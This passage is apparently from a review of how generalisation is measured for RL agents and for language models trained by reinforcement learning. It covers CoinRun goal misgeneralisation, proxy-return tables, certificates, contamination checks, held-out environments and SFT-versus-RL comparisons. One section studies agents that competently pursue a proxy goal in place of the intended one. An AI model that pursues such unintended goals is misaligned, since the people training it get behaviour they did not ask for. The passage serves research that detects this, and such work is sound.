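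Another weakness of the lemma is that it gives no useful bound for some small changes in physics. If we make the pole on the cart 1% longer, the same push leads to a very slightly different next state. Total variation distance ignores how close two states are, so the distance between the two deterministic transitions is 1, the maximum, even though the change would probably make little difference to the agent.

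A very small distance between tasks can therefore guarantee a small drop in score, but a larger distance predicts little unless we know which policies the tasks share. This is consistent with the experiments, in which the Thrower agents' scores hardly fell when the range of starting states became 20 times as wide, while one filled segment ruined the Amidar agent's score. Anyone who wants to use a distance to predict drops should first check it against measured drops for the same kind of agent.

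### A skilled agent with the wrong goal

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is at the far right, so an agent that reaches the end also collects it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random accessible place. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in the new environment but earns little reward, because it appears to be optimising a different reward from the intended one.

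The return alone does not show what has failed. In *CoinRun*, an agent that dies at the first obstacle gets no reward, and neither does one that runs skilfully past the coin. An agent that ignores the coin can also score well by accident. In a replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple policy that cycles at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but it may be due to the trained agent avoiding obstacles better rather than seeking the coin.

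Langosco and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure by counting outcomes. On levels like those in training, they counted how often the agent died or got stuck, which is a failure of capability. On levels with moved coins, they counted how often it reached the end without the coin. For comparison, they calculated how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if it were invisible. The trained agents hit the coin more often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

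When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in another replication, placing training coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. The original agents' failure was therefore also a case where training did not determine the right behaviour, since nothing in it distinguished the coin from the end of the level.

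A further experiment tested whether the agents were instead heading for the end wall or simply moving right. The researchers made the wall permeable, and in all 114 episodes in which an agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a more general measurement, which is to score the same behaviour under two reward functions. In one of their environments, a mouse earns the true reward for reaching some cheese, and a proxy reward for reaching the top left corner, where the cheese usually is in training. Together with a reference agent trained on the new task, the two scores help to separate three explanations:

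| True return | Proxy return | Reference agent's true return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The new task is harder |
| Low | Low | High | The agent's skill did not transfer |
| Low | High | High | The agent pursues the proxy goal |

The proxy return needs a random-policy baseline, because an agent may reach an easy proxy goal by accident. The researcher also has to guess the proxy in advance.

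Their experiments show that a few informative levels may not be enough. They varied the share of training levels in which the cheese was not in the corner. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse kept heading for the corner until this share reached about 10%. In a similar environment, 1% was enough. When 1% of levels separate the two goals and returns lie between 0 and 1, ignoring the cheese lowers an agent's average training return by at most 0.01, so training puts little pressure on it to change. Methods that replay levels with high regret train the agent on more of the informative levels, and all the methods of this kind tested in the cheese maze worked at 1%.

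Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal definition based on whether a goal explains the agent's path better than a rule with no goal does. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of a path τ averaged over policies that pursue various goals, and p_dev(τ) its probability averaged over arbitrary rules with no goal. A policy misgeneralises if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, paths to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while paths that moved at random until they reached a memorised route had about 7%. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition does not specify what counts as low reward. Regret relative to a reference agent would be one way to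 define it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measure goals by making the agent choose between objects. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, most of them with a second object in a later stage of training. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps, so that failing to reach either doesn't count as a preference.

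Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. A model that gave each object a single score per agent correctly predicted, for 90% of held-out pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line followed colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature an agent follows may therefore depend on the particular shapes and colours. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one algorithm and one type of network, so the general pattern they found may not hold elsewhere.

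### Counting violations along a trajectory

All of these measurements summarise whole episodes. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose checking every step instead. Their method applies to a numbered series of tasks with the same physics, in which the start or the goal shifts by a fixed amount from one task to the next. In one series, a car has to drive to a goal without hitting an obstacle. A certificate is a function C(s, i) that gives a number to each state s in task i, and it has to meet four conditions:

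1. It is never negative at safe states along a successful path.
2. It falls by more than a set amount at every step until the agent reaches the goal.
3. It is lower at the start of each task than at the goal of the task before.
4. It is negative at every unsafe state.

The certificate works like a countdown. If it starts at 10, falls by more than 0.5 at each step and cannot go below zero, the path must reach the goal within 20 steps.

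Subramanian and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate such a function, using example paths from a planner on the first four or five tasks. They then ran agents from ten algorithms on six or 15 later tasks and calculated the percentage of states that violated a condition. Algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the later tasks. The researchers call this correlation strong but give no coefficient.

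On tasks with obstacles, violations correlate with failure partly because every step after a collision counts as a violation. A car that crashes after 3 of 30 steps therefore gets a violation score of at least 90%. Tasks without obstacles give better evidence, but even there the score may not match the outcome. An agent may take a safe detour that temporarily raises the certificate's value and still reach the goal, or it may make steady progress and fail at the last step.

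The mathematical guarantee covers only the example paths, and only if the certificate meets all four conditions exactly. On later tasks, the network that evaluates the agents also has to generalise, and an error in its output could look like an error by the agent. The method also needs a planner that can already solve the training tasks. Subramanian and colleagues present it as an alternative to testing agents on large numbers of new tasks. A direct test of that advantage would be to count violations on a few new tasks and use the counts to predict success on the others.

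A violation shows where progress stopped, which can help a researcher find the fault, but it doesn't show why. A car that drives competently to the goal's old position and a car that wanders both stop approaching the new goal, so both violate the second condition. Checking each car's path against the certificate for an earlier task could tell them apart, much as the proxy return does for the mouse.

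## Do these measurements work for language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model is the policy. It observes the text so far, and its action is the text it writes, such as a solution to a maths problem or a command to a website. The context is the particular problem or request. The reward is often 1 if the final answer passes a program's check and 0 otherwise. Many of the studies below use GRPO, an algorithm that generates several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

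Splitting contexts into training and test sets still works for language models, but the test questions may have appeared in the pretraining data. A cart-pole network doesn't have this problem because it starts from random weights, so every starting state is new to it. A language model may also do much better than chance before reinforcement learning begins, so researchers compare its scores before and after. The studies mostly train small open models, with 11 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may behave differently.

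### Test questions from pretraining

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a simple check for contamination, meaning test questions that were in the pretraining data. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and it accurately completed more than half of the questions. Given the first 80%, it answered 63.8% of the problems correctly. Nobody can reliably deduce the missing words of a maths question, so the model had almost certainly been trained on many of these questions.

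MATH500 is held out from this model's reinforcement learning but not from its pretraining. A generalisation gap near zero could therefore mean that the training and test questions appeared equally often in the pretraining data.

One remedy for contamination is to use questions written after the model's release. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 1,209 maths problems and tested it on two years of AIME, an American school competition. Its score rose from 12.1% to 25.8% on the 2024 questions, and from 6.7% to 14.6% on the 2025 questions, which appeared after the model's release. Both scores roughly doubled, so contamination is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. However, the evidence is weak because each year has only 30 questions, and the 2025 gain equals between two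 and three of them.

### Change from the base model

The out-of-task drop works poorly when the two tasks are very different. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on SearchQA, where it answers quiz questions using a search engine, and also tested it on BabyAI, a simple grid world it had not trained on. BabyAI was easier for this model even before training, when it scored 67.0 on BabyAI and 31.2 on SearchQA. After training, it scored 80.3 on BabyAI and 46.1 on new SearchQA questions. The out-of-task drop is therefore −34 points, even though training raised the SearchQA score slightly more, by 14.9 points compared with 13.3 for BabyAI.

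Let B₀ and C₀ be the scores before reinforcement learning on held-out instances of the training task and on the different task. The more useful measures are then

in-domain change = B − B₀, and cross-domain change = C − C₀.

A positive cross-domain change means training helped on the other task, while a negative one means the model lost some ability it already had, which researchers call forgetting. A network that starts from random weights has almost nothing to forget, so this distinction was unnecessary in the older measures.

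B₀ and C₀ depend heavily on the test procedure, which is the weakness of these measures. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) both tested Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH500 before and after reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 71.6% to 79.8% in Yin's study, a gain of 8 points, and from 26.0% to 77.0% in Shi's, a gain of 51 points. The base model and the questions were the same, so the difference in starting scores must come from the prompt, the sampling of responses or the grading.

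A base model often reaches the right answer but gives it in a format that the grading program doesn't accept. Yin and colleagues checked for this and found that only 1.8% of the base model's responses had sound reasoning but the wrong format, so fixing the format could explain little of their 8-point gain. A study with a much lower starting score needs the same check, because its gain may come mainly from the model learning how to present its answers.

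### Held-out tasks and held-out environments

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, define two kinds of test for language-model agents. They divide the tasks of each environment e into two sets with no overlap,

T_e = T_e^train ∪ T_e^val.

In-domain evaluation uses T_e^val, the held-out tasks of an environment in which the agent trained, while cross-domain evaluation uses environments that were not part of training. These usually correspond to within-task and out-of-task generalisation, but not always. For ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the researchers took the in-domain test tasks from the dataset's out-of-domain split, so the in-domain score partly reflects a change of distribution.

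The other environments were the WebShop shopping site, SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target). The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. Each run lasted 150 training steps, where a step is one update of the model. In WebShop and ALFWorld, each update used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, so a run took 19,200 episodes. The researchers averaged the success rates of the last four checkpoints instead of picking the best one, and repeated everything with three seeds.

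The original model hardly ever succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. The researchers therefore made two better starting models. The "WebShop start" was trained with 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The "fine-tuned start" was trained to imitate expert demonstrations in SciWorld and the model's own episodes in WebShop and ALFWorld. Because both had already trained on WebShop, a later test there measures how much the agent retains of what it learned, rather than how well it handles an unfamiliar environment.

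The table shows success percentages before and after training on ALFWorld. "With reasoning" means the agent wrote out its thinking before each action, both in training and in the test.

| Starting model | Training on ALFWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop start | None | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 |
| WebShop start | With reasoning | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| WebShop start | Without reasoning | 77.0 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
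| Fine-tuned start | None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 |
| Fine-tuned start | With reasoning | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuned start | Without reasoning | 73.2 | 1.0 | 6.5 |

From the WebShop start, agents that did not write out their reasoning scored 4 points higher on ALFWorld but lost almost all their ability to complete WebShop tasks. A researcher who looked only at the in-domain score, ALFWorld, would have chosen the worse method for general use. From the fine-tuned start, leaving out the reasoning also made WebShop success collapse, but it lowered the ALFWorld score, so the in-domain effect depends on the starting model.

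Leaving out the reasoning was not always harmful. After training on WebShop from the WebShop start, agents without reasoning solved 17.8% of Sokoban puzzles, while agents with reasoning solved 12.8%. Liu and colleagues report some falls of more than 200%, but a success rate cannot fall by more than 100%, so the rates themselves are a better guide.

Imitation training before reinforcement learning reduced the loss of the skills it covered. After training on Sokoban, WebShop success fell from 34.4% to 15.0% with the WebShop start, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with the fine-tuned start. The effect was the opposite for Sokoban, which was not in the imitation data. After training on WebShop, Sokoban success rose from 12.5% to 12.8% with the WebShop start but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with the fine-tuned start.

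Training on Sokoban or SciWorld preserved other skills better than training on the more realistic ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues suggest that long observations and long plans help, but with only four environments, other differences could explain the ranking. To test whether longer observations help, they added irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training episodes. For agents trained on ALFWorld from the WebShop start, WebShop success rose from 15.2% to 23.8%, while Sokoban success fell from 14.0% to 11.2%. One kind of irrelevant text they propose is a random WebShop page shown on a monitor in the house. If agents see such pages in training, a better WebShop score may partly reflect familiarity with them.

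### Gains and losses across five environments

Xi and colleagues used the same kind of test without any earlier practice on the target environments. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in one of five environments and averaged eight attempts per test task. If S_ij is the score in environment j after training in environment i, and b_j is the score there before training, their two main measures are

ΔHeld-In = S_ii − b_i, and ΔHeld-Out = the average of S_ij − b_j over the four other environments.

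The table gives the changes for the 7-billion-parameter model. TextCraft is a game about crafting items from recipes.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | ΔHeld-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
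| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training raised the score by an average of 41 points in the practised environment and 3.4 points in the held-out ones. The smaller model gained 3.3 points in the held-out environments, almost the same amount.

Averages hide the most useful details here too. Training on BabyAI gives an average held-out change of −3.2, but excluding WebShop makes it +1.8. Xi and colleagues attribute the WebShop failure to the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. The agent comes to rely on the list and then chooses invalid actions where there isn't one. Training on SearchQA helps with WebShop, probably because both require good search queries.

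The target environment matters as much as the training environment. Every kind of training raised BabyAI scores, by 6 to 13 points, but training on WebShop or SearchQA lowered ALFWorld scores. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent that gets the wording wrong receives no hint about how to correct it.

These results seem to conflict with Liu's. Training on ALFWorld more than halved WebShop success for one starting model in Liu's study, but raised the WebShop score by 5.7 points in Xi's. The studies used different base models and training settings. Liu's agents, unlike Xi's, had also already practised WebShop, so they had more skill to lose.

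### Harder instances of a familiar environment

Some tests fall between a new task of the same kind and a new environment. Xi and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model's results to sort each environment's tasks into easy and hard, then trained only on the easy ones. That model's score on hard WebShop tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 after training on hard tasks. Its score on hard SearchQA questions rose from 10.4 to 21.1, compared with 27.0 after training on hard questions. Training on easy tasks therefore produced 94% of the improvement gained by training on hard ones in WebShop, but 64% in SearchQA.

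The training distribution contained no hard tasks, so this is out-of-task generalisation even though Liu's definition would make it in-domain.

In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of change separately. They trained Qwen3-8B on a game where the agent crosses a grid with holes in it by pressing A, B, C or D. Each new environment randomly assigns the letters to directions, and the agent isn't told which is which. The agent does four tasks in a row in the same environment and writes itself a hint after each one. Training raised average reward from 0.18 to 0.45 on the first task, where the agent can only guess the directions, and from 0.28 to 0.76 on the fourth, where it can use its hints.

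The researchers then tested the agent on larger grids with eight tasks in a row, and separately on games it had not trained on, and it improved on both. In one of the new games, a simulated computer terminal, it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, so its improvement there is not evidence that it had learned to use its notes across tasks. The researchers suggest that the tasks in that game had too little in common for notes to help. Improvement in a new domain shows that something useful transferred, but not that it was the skill the researchers meant to teach.

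### Training on the test set

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model gains if it trains on the test questions themselves. Their Oracle Performance Gap, or OPG, is

OPG = (P_test − P_train) / P_test.

P_train is the test score of a model trained on the normal training set, and P_test is the test score of a model trained on the test set, which they call the oracle. The oracle is like a reference agent trained on the new task, except that it practises on the exact questions in the test. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.04% after normal training and 74.00% after training on the test set:

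(74.00 − 74.04) / 74.00 = −0.0005, or −0.05%.

The table gives results for this model on four benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems, DeepScaler has harder maths problems, and HeadQA has healthcare exam questions. The last column shows the gain from training on a tenth of the training set as a share of the gain from training on the full set.

| Benchmark | Before training | 10% of training set | Full training set | Trained on test set | OPG | Share of gain from 10% |
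|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 73.64 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | 92% |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 88.76 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% | 11% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70 | 42.05 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% | 95% |
| HeadQA | 52.24 | 72.94 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% | 90% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are no longer very useful for measuring generalisation, because the test questions are so similar to the training questions that training on the test questions brings no advantage. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities that the model already has. If a few hundred problems are enough to do that, the choice of problems hardly matters. The GSM8K results fit this explanation less well, because the model needed far more than a tenth of that training set.

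The same benchmarks produce large gaps for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. On MATH, the model scored 64.20% after fine-tuning on the test set and 42.00% after fine-tuning on the training set, which gives an OPG of 34.58%. The near-zero gaps therefore depend on the training method as well as the benchmark. But both scores are below the 68.80% the model achieved with no training, so fine-tuning made the model worse, and the "oracle" fine-tuned on the test set was not an upper limit. The two runs also differed in that only the training-set data included worked solutions.

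The scale of the OPG is also easy to misjudge. A method that taught the model nothing would leave its score on MATH at 68.80%, which gives an OPG of only 7%. On GSM8K, the OPG would be less than 4%. Dividing by the oracle's gain instead of its score would make these differences easier to see.

Contamination could also produce an OPG near zero, because a model pretrained on the test questions gains little from training on them again. Chen and colleagues rule this out because training improved on the base model, but that does not follow, since training may help a model use what it has memorised. Their better evidence is that the gap was also small for Llama-3-8B and on medical and logic questions.

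### Difficulty, distance and changed rules

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* also describes three tests that show differences a single score would miss. In the difficulty test, the researchers trained five models, each on one of five levels of MATH problems. Models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy problems did badly on hard ones. The five models had almost the same average score across all levels. In a second version with equal numbers of problems from each level, the models trained on harder problems scored higher. The researchers used the same test set to pick each model's best checkpoint, so these scores are somewhat too high.

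For the distribution test, they collected 44,785 problems and measured their similarity with a language model's numerical representation of each text. They trained on 2,000 closely related problems, then tested on five sets, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The table shows the change from the base model in percentage points.

| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
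|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Each set has only 80 problems, so the larger model's loss of 2.50 points amounts to two problems and could easily be due to chance. The steady decline is more convincing, since five random numbers would fall in this order only once in 120 times. The researchers did not train a model on the distant problems, so we can't tell whether those problems are harder to improve on.

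The counterfactual test replaces a rule in a problem with a false one, such as a new order for arithmetic operations, and counts an answer as correct only if it follows the new rule. Scores fell from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller model and from 74.8% to 41.2% for the larger one. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models were reciting instead of reasoning, and in one example the model did ignore the stated rule. But they give no score for the base model on the altered problems, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning made the models better or worse at following unusual rules, or had no effect.

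### A single training example

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability, very few training problems should be enough. Wang and colleagues tested the extreme case (N = 1) by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one geometry problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems including that one. Its average score over six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

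Another problem that worked about as well was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do every step except the last, a cube root, where its answers varied. The reference answer, 12.8, is slightly inaccurate, since the cube root of 2,048 is about 12.7.

Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight responses to each copy, or 1,024 attempts. The model learned to answer the training problem within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand further steps. With the geometry problem, the average over the six benchmarks rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's solutions to its one training problem contained more and more meaningless text in several languages, while its solutions to test problems remained readable and mostly correct. An agent trained on a single game level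 normally fails on other levels, so context-efficiency means something very different when the policy already has most of the skill before reinforcement learning starts.

The researchers chose their examples by first training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's success on each one varied. The context budget was therefore, strictly, 1,209. This matters little, because almost every problem they tried raised the MATH500 score by about 30 points, including some at the bottom of the ranking. The exceptions were a problem with a wrong reference answer and one that was too hard for the model.

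A control experiment produced most of the gain without any reward. The researchers trained the model only to spread its probabilities more evenly, without telling it whether any answer was correct, and its MATH500 score rose 27.4 points to 63.4%. Training with the sail problem and an absurd reference answer, 929725, gave 64.4%. The base model had often trailed off without a final answer, so much of the improvement probably came from fixing this. A reward-free control could serve as a baseline, as random play does for games. Compared with that baseline, learning from correct answers added about 10 points, rather than the 38 measured from the base model.

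The result is weaker for other models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 40.8% to 45.8% with one example and to 43.2% with 1,209, so one example again did at least as well as the larger set, but the gain was much smaller. A distilled model that already wrote long solutions averaged 44.3% over the six benchmarks with one example and 47.9% with 16, so more examples helped that model.

Training on one example or on unrelated prompts can also improve performance in other subjects. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen maths problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked better still. Yin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 conversational prompts, using a second model to score the quality of its responses. The trained model's MATH500 score rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as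 much as when they used maths problems with checked answers.

Training may do more than bring out existing ability. If it only made a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, the base model should catch up when it gets many attempts at each problem. In Yin's study, the trained models still solved more AIME problems than the base model when each had 32 attempts, though the base model might catch up with hundreds.

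### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose rules or appearance change between training and test. In a card game, the model has to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always includes the rule. In a street navigation task, the model trains with compass directions such as "north" and has to use directions such as "left" in the test. Other tests change the city or the colour of the cards.

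All the models began from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. The researchers then trained them further with either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each method. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts at the changed tasks, except for the tests with new direction names, where it gives the percentage of correct steps.

| Task | Change in the test | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
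|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | Card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | Card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | Direction names | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | Direction names | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, as images | Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, with images | City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Every score fell after fine-tuning and rose after reinforcement learning. The size of the drop in navigation may be a poor measure of the model's ability to navigate, because a model that keeps answering "north" where the test requires "left" scores close to zero however well it can find the route.

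The paper's title is broader than its results. Reinforcement learning did not improve the original model that had not been fine-tuned, because its rambling responses earned no usable reward. It also failed to restore the performance of a model that had been fine-tuned too much. In the card game, reinforcement learning helped more when the model could revise its answer more times after feedback. Success under the changed rule rose by 6 points with ten rounds of feedback, but by only half a point with one.

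Shi and colleagues trained models from the same base on the same dataset and found a similar contrast on general knowledge. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 score to 69.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 71.4%. Both methods lowered the model's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but reinforcement learning lowered it only from 77.6% to 76.1%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%.

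However, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning do not get the same amount of data from the same questions. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that their reinforcement learning run generated eight responses to each maths problem, whereas fine-tuning normally uses one.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct response per problem gave a lower average, but the difference shrank as they matched the data more closely:

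- With about 39,000 correct responses, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, fine-tuning came close to it.
- With about 138,000 responses, matching the total and including about 98,000 wrong ones, fine-tuning did as well.
- With the same total but 90% of the responses from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning did better.

The wrong responses may help because many contain correct intermediate steps. Hou and colleagues also found that larger datasets cover more of the rarely used solution methods, and that models trained on larger datasets use these methods more often on other kinds of questions.

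Some of the low scores for fine-tuning are probably due to the format of the answers. After fine-tuning on one Qwen3-14B response per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where most questions have ten options and guessing would score about 10%. In Yin's study, a model fine-tuned on maths solutions scored 10.1% on a science test with four options, where guessing would score 25%. A model that had only forgotten the subject would score close to chance, so these models must often have failed to give an answer that the grading program could recognise. Reporting the score for random guessing alongside the results would make such failures obvious.

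Hou's results show that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently generalise poorly. They leave open whether it can replace reinforcement learning, because nine tenths of the best dataset came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. A comparison of the two methods should also include the resources used for that earlier training.
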